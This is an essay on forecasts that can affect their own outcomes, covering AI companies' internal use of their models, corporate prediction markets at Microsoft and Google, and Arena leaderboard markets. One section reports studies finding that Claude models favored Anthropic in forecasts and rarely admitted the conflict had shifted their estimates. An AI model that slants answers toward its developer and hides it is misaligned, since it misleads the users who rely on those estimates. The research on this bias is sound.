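There is no documented case of an AI company basing a decision on its own model's forecast. Such decisions could go unrecorded, because companies rarely publish their planning discussions and an employee may not remember which part of a plan came from a chatbot. At Anthropic, staff still rarely hand a task over to Claude completely, and lawyers review everything it drafts for them (Fast Company). But a person who makes the final decision can still rely on a model's estimate.

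If a developer's staff do ask the company's own model for a forecast, it is more likely to influence a decision than public odds are, because the model, the people who read its forecast and the people who make the decision are all in one organization. A public forecast reaches a decision-maker only by chance, while an employee who asks the model whether a June launch is realistic already has a decision to make.

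The company's model may also have access to better information than an outsider does. Claude Tag can search the chat channels and documents it has access to, so it might find evidence that three teams have fallen behind before their managers tell the chief executive. The argument that leaders already know more than the forecaster is therefore much weaker in this case.

Finally, a forecast can affect a launch without being published, because the same model may serve thousands of employees. Suppose the engineering, legal and marketing teams each ask it whether a product will launch in June, and it gives each a probability of about 30 percent. Every team concludes that the others will probably be late, so none hurries, and the launch slips to July. If the forecast had been 80 percent, they might all have been ready in June.

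The three teams may also mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. If the errors in a thousand answers from one model have a correlation of 0.9, those answers are worth only about 1.1 independent forecasts. Shared instructions could make the answers more alike. Anthropic's staff save successful methods as "Skills" that colleagues can reuse, so a planning Skill that included a forecast could give every team the same estimate.

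An outside observer would struggle to prove that a model's forecast had changed a launch date, because the model can also change the date by doing the work. In September 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, said that the model Astra had raised his team's productivity so much before its general release that they brought some plans forward by six months. Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, quotes this as an example of the advantage AI companies get from using their models first. If Astra had also predicted the earlier dates, an observer might have attributed the change to the prediction.

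### Whether models favor their own developer

If staff use their company's model for planning, its excessive optimism about the company can affect their decisions. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn that developers might deliberately bias their models' forecasts. They also warn that AI forecasts might be self-fulfilling. Forecasts can also be biased unintentionally.

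In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested for such a bias with two forecasting questions. In one, a user considering an investment in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop within five years. In the other, the user shares a tweet arguing that language models won't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and asks how likely it is that any company will reach AGI with them. The researchers varied only which of six AI companies the user or the tweet mentioned. Both questions are about the whole industry, so the company named should not affect the forecast.

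Claude models gave the bubble a lower chance of popping when the investment was in Anthropic, and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave AGI a higher chance when the tweet tagged Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT models showed no bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

The researchers also estimated what share of the answers the bias had affected. They took the median answer for the other companies as a dividing line, so that half of those answers were on the side that favored the company mentioned. If *f* is the share on that side when the prompt mentions the model's own developer, the estimate is

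(*f* − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5).

For example, if 65 percent of the answers were on the favorable side, the bias would have affected 30 percent of them.

A user would often have had trouble spotting that a conflict of interest had changed Claude's estimate. On the bubble question, Claude frequently mentioned the conflict in its reasoning but rarely admitted that it had changed the estimate. On the AGI question, Claude usually didn't mention a conflict.

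The bubble question may be flawed, because a model could reasonably read it as partly about whether the particular company was a good investment. The tweet doesn't have this problem. The comparison between developers is also not entirely fair, because the researchers designed most of their tests by trying them on Claude first. GPT models weren't neutral in every test. On one of two datasets, OpenAI's Codex gave higher marks to answers labeled as coming from GPT-4o than to those labeled as coming from Claude Opus 3. Claude Code did the reverse. Telling the programs to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

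Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, found a similar pattern when models discussed news rather than forecasting. They asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative stories concerning those companies, and had other models rate how favorable the answers were. On a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no bias, the models' bias toward their own developer was 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear bias. For all four companies with a bias, the newest model had the least, although the newest models may also be better at noticing that they are being tested.

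A model may favor a company simply because it has been told that the company developed it. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models told they were Kingo, a fictional model, strongly preferred Ramp AI, Kingo's fictional developer.

Nobody seems to have tested whether Claude is too confident that Anthropic will launch a model on time. A test could give Claude, GPT and Gemini the same questions about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before the answers were known. Just changing the developer's name in a question to Claude wouldn't work, because Anthropic and OpenAI may have different chances of meeting a deadline. If Claude were more optimistic than the other models about Anthropic, but not about OpenAI or Google, that would suggest a bias or inside knowledge. Comparing the forecasts with the outcomes would show which, since inside knowledge should make Claude's forecasts about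 Anthropic more accurate.

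## Release dates and what software companies learned from forecasting their own

An AI company can launch a model only after finishing several separate jobs. It has to train the model, fix its worst faults, and test whether it can do anything dangerous. It also needs enough computers to serve customers on the first day, and it may have to let a government examine the model. Managers can set a release date long before this work is done, but they will miss it if even one job isn't finished by then.

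A launch can be late even when every team is likely to finish on time. Suppose a launch depends on five jobs, each with a 90 percent chance of being ready on the planned day, and that delays are independent. The chance that all five are ready is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. Each team can honestly report that it will probably be on time, and a manager who hears all five reports may not realize that the chance of launching on time is only a little better than even.

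### What can change late

Scope is usually the easiest thing to change. If one of the five jobs is an optional feature, such as a new voice mode, managers can postpone it, which raises the chance of an on-time launch to 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. Safety testing is less predictable, because an alarming result in the last week can add a month. Managers in a hurry can also shorten the tests, which is the most worrying response to a forecast of delay. If computers are scarce, the company can launch to fewer customers. A rival's launch can move the date in either direction, since managers may rush to avoid looking behind or wait a week to get more press coverage.

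Governments can also delay or reverse a launch. In October 2026 Lawfare described a US executive order from June that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Meanwhile, Polymarket traders bet on when US customers would get Claude Fable 5 back. On June 16 a contract that paid $1 if it returned by the end of July cost about 65 cents, according to The Monexus (2026).

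Anthropic's managers could do little in response to that price while they waited for officials to change their minds. But when an unfinished feature is delaying a launch, managers can usually drop it in an afternoon. How much a company can change a release date in response to the price therefore depends on what is holding up the launch.

### When a model counts as released

Polymarket traders bet more than $59 million on whether the company would launch its US platform before the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). In November Polymarket opened the platform to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether that made it "live". The question went to a vote on a blockchain.

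AI companies also launch in stages. A model may go to a few hundred testers first, then to paying subscribers and only later to everyone, so its release date can be ambiguous. Accrue's *Project Helix release by June 30, 2026?*, a question about Microsoft's next Xbox console, avoids some of this ambiguity by requiring that the general public be able to buy the console. An announcement or unveiling is not enough. Microsoft must also acknowledge the console as part of Project Helix, so the company could change the answer just by giving it a different name. The same could happen with a question about "GPT-7" if OpenAI chose another number for its next model.

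A question's wording also affects how easily the company can influence the answer. If a limited preview counts as a release, a manager embarrassed by talk of a delay can produce a Yes with almost no effort by giving a few hundred testers access. Embarrassment is much less likely to change the outcome if only general availability counts, because the company then needs the computers and must have finished its tests.

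### Reactions to a forecast

When a team reads that it will probably be late, it may relax, because nobody will be surprised by a delay. People may also lose heart or move to other projects. *Workers, Place Your Bets* (King, 2006) quotes the economist Justin Wolfers on this danger: "Everyone jumps off a sinking ship." But managers who read the same forecast may cut a feature and meet the deadline.

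A forecast that the launch will be on time can also make a delay more or less likely. It may reassure people who ought to be looking for problems. But it may also commit them to the date, because the sales staff start making promises to customers and a delay becomes more expensive.

These reactions affect how good the forecasters look. Suppose a launch would have a 50 percent chance of being on time if nobody forecast it, and a market puts the chance at 20 percent. By the formula for the expected Brier score, the market would score:

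- (0.2 − 0.5)² + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.34 if nobody reacts;
- (0.2 − 0.35)² + 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.25 if the team loses heart and the true chance falls to 35 percent;
- (0.2 − 0.7)² + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.46 if managers cut a feature and the true chance rises to 70 percent.

Lower scores are better, so the traders look best when their pessimism does harm and worst when it helps to rescue the launch.

The closest evidence of how staff really react comes from older software companies that let employees bet on their own deadlines.

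### Microsoft's schedule markets

In August 2004 a manager in Microsoft's testing organization asked Todd Proebsting, a researcher at the company, to predict when the manager's team would finish a program for other Microsoft programmers. It was due in November. *Bet on It!* (Cherry, 2007) describes the market Proebsting set up. Employees could bet that the program would ship before November, in one of the four months from November to February, or after February. The bettors included the team, other developers, managers of related teams and programmers who would use the software. Each received $50 to bet with.

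Proebsting later spoke about Microsoft's markets at two conferences, where several listeners took notes. According to one participant's notes on CommerceNet's website, the first market quickly showed that the project was in serious trouble, although the employees betting had assured management that it was on track. The project manager responded by changing the milestones, which made the bets on the completion date worthless, even for traders who had correctly predicted a delay. Proebsting worded later questions more carefully.

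Bayesian Investor's *Prediction Markets Summit* (2005), another listener's account of the same conference, reports that the market predicts the ship date much better than the manager does. The price fluctuates, however, because traders don't know whether managers will cut features to meet the deadline. The contract also didn't adequately specify what would happen if the product changed significantly. According to Inkling Markets' *Inkling Presents at Yahoo's Prediction Market "Confab" and Additional Thoughts* (2006), Proebsting told a conference at Yahoo a year later about a team that cut features after learning that everyone expected it to be late. The team made the date, and nobody was fired.

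These accounts are second-hand and may not all concern the same project. Even if they do, it is unclear whether the manager moved the milestones or kept the date by doing less. Still, this is probably the best documented case of a forecast changing a software launch. The manager saw the odds and changed the plan, which changed what the traders had been betting on.

However, the traders included the people writing the software, so they could tell the manager something new. Ordinary bettors on Polymarket can't do that for OpenAI. The Microsoft case is therefore weaker evidence about public odds than about forecasts made inside an AI company, including those that staff get from a model with access to internal messages.

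Microsoft went on to run more of these markets. *Prediction Markets at Microsoft* (Berg, 2007) lists 12 on schedules, in six product groups, and others on bugs, hiring and sales. Berg, who worked on the company's markets, called the schedule markets "extremely accurate, sometimes uncannily so". The highest-priced time period was usually right, and when it wasn't, the right one was usually next to it. But Microsoft had too little data to score the forecasts properly and often had no official forecast to compare them with.

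Berg reported that some schedule markets undermined management, and that in one extreme case someone "pulled the plug" before the market was due to close. All participants could see the odds, so they might learn of a delay before their managers had a plan for it. According to the summary of talks at the *Conference on Corporate Applications of Prediction/Information Markets* (2007), Berg said that the markets could work so well that they intimidated managers. Nobody was interested in the forecast when a project was on time, or had time for it when the project was late. Most groups found the markets an interesting experiment, but the early adopters didn't make them part of their normal business.

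Berg's list of problems included "self-fulfilling late forecasts", because one person could conceivably delay a project into a later time period. For example, someone who had bet on December might work a little slowly at the end of November. Berg gave no actual case of this.

The markets' accuracy doesn't show whether forecasts of delay discouraged teams and so helped cause the delays. A good record could come from well-informed traders, from discouraged teams, or from both. The accuracy does suggest that forecasts of delay fairly rarely led managers to get a release back on schedule. If they had done so often, the markets would have been wrong more often, unless prices adjusted to the new plans in time.

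In *Discussion of Microsoft PredictionPoint* (2007), a comment on Berg's talk, the economist Robin Hanson found it striking that such a successful method had attracted so little interest. One of his explanations was that managers want room to fudge. People tend to promise dates that are too early, and bosses like software managers who do this because it seems to show ability. A manager who chose an ambitious date to impress the boss or motivate the team may already know it is unrealistic. An accurate forecast of delay would then not change the manager's beliefs, but it might embarrass them if the boss saw it.

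### Optimism at Google

Google's internal market was much larger. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, studied its 270 questions and 70,706 trades from April 2005 to September 2007. Of 6,425 employees with accounts, 1,463 traded at least once. They used a play currency, the Gooble, which Google converted into raffle tickets for $10,000 in prizes each quarter. Many questions were about whether the company would meet a quarterly goal, such as finishing a product on time.

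Each possible answer had its own one-Gooble contract, and the researchers compared what traders paid for it with what it returned. For 157 questions, they could rank the answers by how good they would be for Google. Traders overpaid for the good answers by about 10 percentage points relative to neutral ones.

This optimism came entirely from questions about outcomes that Google's employees could most directly control, such as whether a project would finish on time or a new office would open. Traders were not overly optimistic about demand for Google's products or about outside events. In markets with only two answers, the better answer for Google cost 46 percent of a Gooble on average but came true only about 20 percent of the time, counting each trade equally.

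On the company's blog, Cowgill (2008) gave a different figure for the overall bias, writing in *The flow of information at the Googleplex* that good outcomes were "overpriced by 20%". Cowgill didn't show the calculation, but there are two easy ways to get 20 from the paper's 10 percentage points. The 20% could be relative to a contract's value. A contract worth 50 percent of a Gooble that costs 60 percent is 10 points too expensive, which is 20 percent of its value. Or the 20% could be the difference between good and bad outcomes. The paper's 10 points are the difference between good and neutral outcomes, so if bad outcomes were underpriced by the same amount, the difference between good and bad would be 20 points.

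Mood seems to explain part of the bias. When Google's share price rose 2 percent, the bias was 4.4 points larger the next day. Newly hired employees were also more optimistic than others, and the bias shrank over the two and a half years as traders gained experience.

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) reanalyzed the Google trades and added markets at Ford and Koch Industries, which refines oil and makes chemicals and paper. In Google's 38 markets on finishing projects, traders priced the on-time outcome about 24 points too high. Members of the project team and their friends were especially likely to bet on good news. They may have been overconfident or have wanted their managers to see favorable odds.

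Koch's traders bet almost entirely on events outside the company, such as commodity prices and elections, and showed almost no bias. This fits the idea that people are too optimistic about what they control. But Koch also chose its traders for their expertise, and they traded more than four times as often as Google's, so their lack of control over the events may not be the only reason they showed so little bias.

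Ford used its prediction markets to forecast weekly sales and the results of focus groups on possible car features. The markets' sales forecasts had a squared error 25 percent lower than those of Ford's own expert, although the sample was too small to rule out luck. Ford said in 2011 that it had decided against a bike carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner because of the trading. Focus group results settled the bets, so Ford's decision did not affect the outcomes.

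### Could the odds have changed Google's results?

Google displayed the odds on the home page of its internal website, and traders still expected too many projects to finish on time. The optimistic odds evidently weren't enough to keep projects on schedule, and they may have made some teams complacent. Suppose the market correctly gives a project an 80 percent chance of finishing on time, but the team sees the odds and relaxes, and the chance falls to 60 percent. The market price is then 20 points too high, and a researcher who sees only prices and outcomes can't tell whether the traders were naive or the team was complacent.

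An experiment could separate the two. Cowgill and Zitzewitz originally hoped to choose at random which goals would have a market and then check whether Google did better or worse on those. They dropped the idea because there were so few goals that only an implausibly large effect would have been detectable. A rough calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose 38 projects have a market, another 38 do not, and projects normally have a 50 percent chance of finishing on time. The standard error of the difference between the groups is

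√(0.25/38 + 0.25/38) ≈ 0.115.

An effect usually has to be about 2.8 times the standard error for a study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The market would therefore have to change the chance of finishing on time by about 32 percentage points. AI companies launch only a few major models a year, so they would need even longer to collect enough cases.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz give an anecdote about Google, which had tried and failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project. Traders had bet heavily against its succeeding. At a company-wide meeting, one of Google's leaders joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing", then announced that Google had changed its plans for the team and made hard decisions about the type of candidate it wanted. Google met the goal that quarter. The low odds may have embarrassed the leaders into acting, which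 would make this a self-defeating forecast, but six failures in a row would have been embarrassing even without a market.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four other companies, which they do not name, where senior managers had a prediction market shut down or limited after traders forecast problems with a project.

### Why Google avoided the most sensitive questions

Google's first market, called Prophit, faded after its founders left. In 2020 employees started another, Gleangen, which gathered more than 175,000 predictions from over 10,000 people. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported that staff said they saw no evidence of executives paying much attention to it when making decisions. Gleangen's most popular use seemed to be predicting when employees would have to return to the office. Schwarz's history of the two markets, *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024),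 also describes a company that could produce forecasts but struggled to make them useful to decision-makers.

The choice of questions was part of the problem. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, said in an interview quoted by Astral Codex Ten that the company most wanted probabilities for very sensitive events, such as whether an acquisition planned by a small group would go through. But anyone who looked at the odds might then count as an insider under SEC rules. The organizers had to find questions that mattered to Google but didn't reveal financially critical information, which Varian said was "not so easy to do". Google still covered more than 60 percent of its quarterly goals, but it left out those that mattered most to its share price, such as revenue from advertising auctions.

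The launch of a flagship AI model can be as sensitive as an acquisition, so an AI company that copied Google's internal prediction market might have to leave out the launch dates it most wanted to forecast. A manager who privately asks the company's own model for an estimate doesn't spread the answer as a market would, which is another reason to expect such forecasts to have more influence than an internal market.

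### Markets on personal goals

Manifold's users often open markets about themselves, such as whether they will finish a thesis draft by Friday. They can watch the price and trade on it, and they usually report the outcome too. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compares 6,150 of these markets, created by 1,660 people, with 6,272 markets from other users on outside events, such as elections and technology releases.

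In markets on personal goals, final prices averaged 49.4 percent but the outcomes happened 45.0 percent of the time, so traders were too optimistic by 4.4 points. For outside events the gap was 0.9 points. About a third of the difference between the two kinds of market disappears when comparing markets with similar prices, trading volumes and durations. For personal goals that were still uncertain, with final prices between 20 and 80 percent, the final price was 9.4 points too high on average.

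Most of the optimism about personal goals came from traders other than the market's creator. Nearly all the markets opened at 50 percent. During the first day, human traders other than the creator lowered the price of outside events by an average of 4.5 points, toward the rate at which such events happen. They lowered the price of personal goals by only 0.8 points. That figure excludes questions about unwanted outcomes, such as a relapse or an illness, which these traders didn't overprice.

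When a market was about someone's own goal, that person's trades accounted for 38 percent of the price's total movement toward the right answer, compared with 9 percent for the creators of markets on outside events. Almost half of the contribution from people with goals came on the last day. Employees of AI companies have similar knowledge about a launch, but OpenAI, for one, forbids its employees to trade on it, so public prices may lack the late corrections that insiders could provide.

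Chen and colleagues did not test whether the odds changed people's behavior. In the earlier research they cite, putting money or reputation at stake can help people follow through, but public recognition of an intention can make them feel they have already succeeded. As at Google, prices and outcomes alone can't show whether traders expected too much of people or people relaxed when they saw good odds.

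A company preparing a launch, like a person pursuing a goal, controls much of the outcome, knows more than most bettors and can read the odds. But people on Manifold choose their own questions and usually want the answer to be Yes, while strangers write most questions about AI launches. If OpenAI plans to launch in August, its managers may not care about a market on a June launch. The markets also differ, since a typical personal goal attracted only nine traders besides its creator, and they bet play money.

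The optimism may not carry over to companies either. People achieved the outcomes they named less than half the time, whereas most of the technology questions that Wang and colleagues collected resolved Yes. A company may have more reason to meet a date it has announced than a person has to keep a plan to go to the gym, because missing the date would disappoint customers and investors.

The biggest difference is that a personal goal is easier to influence than a release date. A person who sees low odds can go to the gym that evening, but a manager can't finish the safety tests or find more computers alone. The personal-goal markets are most relevant to small decisions that a single manager can make, such as whether to let a few hundred testers in before Friday.

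## Benchmark scores and leaderboard rankings

A benchmark score depends on what a model can do, how someone tests it and which results they publish. In the short run, a forecast hardly affects what the model can do. If bettors predict in mid-December that OpenAI will have the best model at the end of the month, OpenAI can't train a much better one by New Year's Eve. But it may have a finished model it can submit sooner, or a different version it can submit instead.

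Developers decide which model to submit and when. They may also choose the effort setting, which controls how long the model works on each answer, and the tools it can use, such as web search. A developer that runs the test itself can keep a bad result private.

A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on the program used to run it and on its effort setting. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main results for the same model. Astra scored 62.7 percent with a standard program that lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9 percent with a program that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. With the standard program, Astra scored 17.5 percent at low effort and reached 62.7 percent only at the maximum setting.

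### A market on the best model

The rules of Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* fit in one paragraph. The answer comes from Arena, the leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Polymarket settles the market as follows:

1. It checks Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern time on December 31, 2026, with a setting called style control switched off.
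2. The company that owns the highest-ranked model wins.
3. If two models share a rank, the one with the higher Arena score wins, including any decimals that the leaderboard doesn't show.
4. If the scores are also equal, the company that comes first in the alphabet wins.

If Arena's website is down at noon, the market stays open and uses the first check after the site returns. If the site never returns, Polymarket will use another source, which the rules don't name.

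Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from pairwise contests. If two models have scores *a* and *b*, the chance that voters prefer the first is

1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)).

An 8-point lead is enough to win the whole market, even though it means voters prefer the leader's answer about 51 percent of the time.

Suppose that company A leads with 1502 points and company B's best listed model has 1495. B has also finished a new model that will score 1510. (All these numbers are invented.)

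| | New model listed on December 29 | New model listed on January 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's best score at noon on December 31 | 1502 | 1502 |
| B's best score at noon on December 31 | 1510 | 1495 |
| Winner | B | A |

B's new model is equally good in both cases. A delay of four days changes the answer.

B has to submit the model early enough for people to vote on it. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a score appears, and typically more. The wait can differ between rankings. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that Astra, at maximum effort, entered the web development ranking on September 5, 2026, but the text ranking only on September 11. Google's Gemini 4 Argon entered the text ranking on September 30, the last day of the month. The changelog doesn't give the hour of entry, which could decide a market that checks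 the ranking at noon.

The top-ranked model has changed this quickly before. In November 2024, a Gemini model took the lead on the 14th, a version of ChatGPT took it on the 20th, and another Gemini model took it on the 21st.

A company can win before its model is generally available. Arena lists a model early if the developer lets people chat with it on Arena, publicly promises a full release within two weeks and confirms in writing that the released model will be identical. If the developer breaks the promise, Arena removes the score, but a market based on that score would probably have paid out by then.

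Scores also depend partly on luck. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a score is about 11 points. If the true score of B's model is 1510 and A's score of 1502 is well established, B's model has about a 23 percent chance of scoring below A's.

### Style control

People tend to prefer answers that are long and neatly formatted, even if the content is no better. Style control tries to remove this advantage. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how it works. Arena normally estimates one number for each model's strength. With style control on, it also estimates how much votes depend on an answer's length and on its headings, bold text and lists. The chance that the left-hand model wins becomes

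sigmoid(β_left − β_right + γ*z*),

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability, the βs are the models' strengths, *z* measures the differences in style, and γ measures how much voters care about them. For length, *z* is the difference between the two answers divided by their combined length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (pieces of words) therefore count as almost equal, with a difference of 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

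Length mattered much more than formatting. When Li and colleagues applied the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. They warn that the correction could also penalize real quality, since an answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better.

Polymarket has run separate markets for the two settings, using "best" for the ranking with style control off and "top" for the one with it on. Its *Which company has top AI model end of June?* attracted 1,747 traders and about $1 million in 2026. Style control is on by default at Arena, according to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of November?*, so visitors see the ranking used in the "best" markets only if they change the setting. A developer also has more control over that ranking, because it can train or instruct a model to write longer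 answers.

The April 30, 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allowed developers to choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. This option no longer appears in the current policy.

### How the tie rule changed

The tie rule was simpler in 2025. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* reproduces the rules of a market that drew $4.7 million in bets and resolved to Google. The company with the highest Arena score won, and ties went to the company first in alphabetical order, so Alibaba would have won any tie it was in. The same rule still applied in February 2026, according to Accrue's *Which company has the third best AI model end of February?*.

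The June and December 2026 markets instead resolve by rank first, then by score, including decimals the leaderboard doesn't show, and then by alphabetical order. Suppose the leaderboard shows 1501 for both Google and xAI, but their exact scores are 1501.1 and 1501.4. The 2025 rule would have treated this as a tie and made Google the winner alphabetically, whereas xAI wins under the later rule because its exact score is higher.

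The later steps may never matter, because Arena also changed its rankings. It used to let models share a rank, and Li and colleagues mention a tie for first place on difficult requests. Arena now gives every model a different rank, based on its score, and shows the uncertainty separately as a *rank spread*, the range of ranks a model could have given the margins of error. Two models are statistically tied if their rank spreads overlap, but Polymarket still pays out in full on the one ranked first.

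In one August 2026 market, traders bet on models instead of companies. On one copy of Polymarket's *Best AI model on August 31?*, they gave "claude-opus-5-high" a 53 percent chance and "claude-opus-5-max" 45 percent. These are the same model at two effort settings. In a market on companies, a win by either would have counted for Anthropic, but here traders were mostly guessing which setting voters would prefer.

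### Testing many versions in private

Developers can test several versions of a model on Arena under code names before releasing one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how this affects the rankings, using records of about 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 developers. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper on Chatbot Arena, reports that Meta tested 27 private model versions there in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested 10 between January and March. Meta's total was 43 including Arena's separate ranking for models that read images. A developer could look at the private scores and publish only the version it liked best.

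The best of several scores is higher on average than a typical one, even when all the versions are equally good. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of 10 averages about 1.5σ above the mean, the best of 20 about 1.9σ and the best of 50 about 2.2σ. The benefit in points therefore depends on σ, which includes both luck in the voting and real differences between versions.

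Singh and colleagues simulated the benefit, but their paper gives two inconsistent figures. They say in one place that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points, which implies a σ of about 65, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50, which implies a σ of about 27.

*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by LMArena (now Arena), objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily, and estimates the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Luck alone would produce a similar benefit. With 3,000 votes the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical versions would score about 14 points too high. LMArena also argues that this advantage disappears as new votes come in, and that any larger gain has to come from a better model, which a good benchmark should help developers find.

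The researchers also tried it themselves, first submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the difference was within the margin of error. That is correct, but a market with a fixed check time resolves on the leaderboard as it stands at that time, regardless of margins of error. The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, although part of that gap may also have been luck.

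The dispute about luck and quality matters less for a forecasting question. If B passes A because B tested 20 versions and picked the best, the market still resolves for B. New votes will gradually remove the effect of luck, but perhaps not before noon on December 31.

A developer can also train specifically for Arena. Singh and colleagues trained a model partly on Arena data, which raised its win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena points out that this test uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

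The best-known controversy involved a version of Llama 4 that Meta had customized to appeal to voters. This version did very well on Arena, but Meta released a different one to the public. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made the customization clearer.

### What Arena has changed since

Arena requires a model listed before release to match the released version, which addresses the problem with Llama 4. Since September 18, 2025, it has also marked scores based on votes from anonymous tests as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in after the release. Arena keeps a public list of retired models, and LMArena published the code that calculates the rankings.

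Arena did not accept the two most important recommendations from Singh and colleagues, which were to publish the scores of all private versions and to limit how many a developer could test, perhaps to three at a time. The current policy still allows multiple versions, subject to Arena's capacity, and lets developers withdraw unreleased models. Arena also has a commercial interest in keeping developers happy because, according to its *FAQ*, it supports itself partly by selling evaluations to AI companies. The "preliminary" mark warns readers, but the December market's rules make no exception for preliminary scores.

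Arena's own decisions can also affect the ranking. In May 2026 it started counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests between two models, and warned that scores could shift slightly. Even a slight shift can change which model ranks first when the leaders are a few points apart.

Bettors also have a motive to interfere with the voting. If a model has 10,000 evenly split votes, 100 extra wins raise its score by about 3 points. Voters don't see the models' names before they vote, but they might recognize a model by its style. Arena removes votes when a model reveals its identity, and since September 2025 it has also removed votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns.

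### Whether the markets are useful

Schwarz, in Asterisk, finds weekly markets too short to inform a decision and also objects to Arena as a measure. Arena counts votes instead of checking whether a model has completed a task correctly, and Schwarz writes that AI experts don't consider it credible. More betting may not make short markets more accurate, since Schwarz found no statistically significant relationship between the amount traded and accuracy among markets that lasted less than 90 days.

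The criticism of Arena is a little harsh, since a company choosing a model for a customer chatbot may reasonably care which answers people prefer. But the company would also want to know how large the preference is, and it would learn little from a market that pays the same whether the top model leads by 1 point or 50. The top model can also change a week later.

### Scores from developers and from outsiders

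Many benchmarks are scored against correct answers rather than by votes. Developers often run these tests on their own models and publish the results at launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists dozens of scores, each the maximum at any effort setting. OpenAI ran its models in its research environment or through its programming interface (API), so customers using ChatGPT may get slightly different results. On one programming test, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions about following a project's conventions and avoiding unnecessary files, similar to those in its own coding product.

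OpenAI discloses all this, and it also published unfavorable scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, it reported 57.2 percent for Astra and 65.0 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But a forecasting question that accepts "the score OpenAI reports" lets OpenAI choose the test conditions. The question "Will OpenAI report more than 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3?" would resolve Yes with Astra's 99.9 percent, but it would resolve No if the criteria required ARC Prize's standard program.

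Two developers can also publish different scores for the same model. OpenAI notes that it reported Claude's results on a computer-use test with the official settings, whereas Anthropic had used modified tasks and grading.

An outside tester can fix the conditions in advance. FrontierMath is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that also tests models on them. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives possible reasons why Epoch AI's results for OpenAI's o3 models differed from OpenAI's own. OpenAI may have used a more powerful program around the models, given them more computing time, or tested them on a different selection of problems, 180 instead of 290.

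Outside testers still depend on developers for access. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that researchers there first tested GPT-5 Pro through the ordinary web app, and used their usual program only after OpenAI offered an API. Each run solved six problems, or 13 percent, but not the same six. If a forecasting question had required the usual program, OpenAI could have delayed the answer by delaying the API.

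Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* explains that OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, along with their solutions. Epoch kept the other 20 private. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 percent of the private ones, so there is no sign that the access helped.

### How quickly a threshold expires

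Many benchmark questions are about whether a score will pass a certain number, and these can become pointless within months. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* opened on the day Epoch announced the tier in July 2025, when the best score was 6.25 percent. On one copy of the page, traders gave a 50 percent chance that the best score at the end of the year would be between 10 and 20 percent.

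When GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 percent in March 2026, a question about passing 80 percent by the end of the year would still have looked interesting. By September, OpenAI's launch table for Astra listed four models above 80 percent, including Astra at 97.6 percent.

On June 12, 2026, Epoch released a revised version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42 percent of its problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The scores of 38 and 97.6 percent are therefore not strictly comparable. A question written in March would also have needed a rule about which version counted. If the answer key has errors, even a perfect mathematician can't score 100 percent, so a high threshold might be impossible to reach on the old version and easy on the new one.

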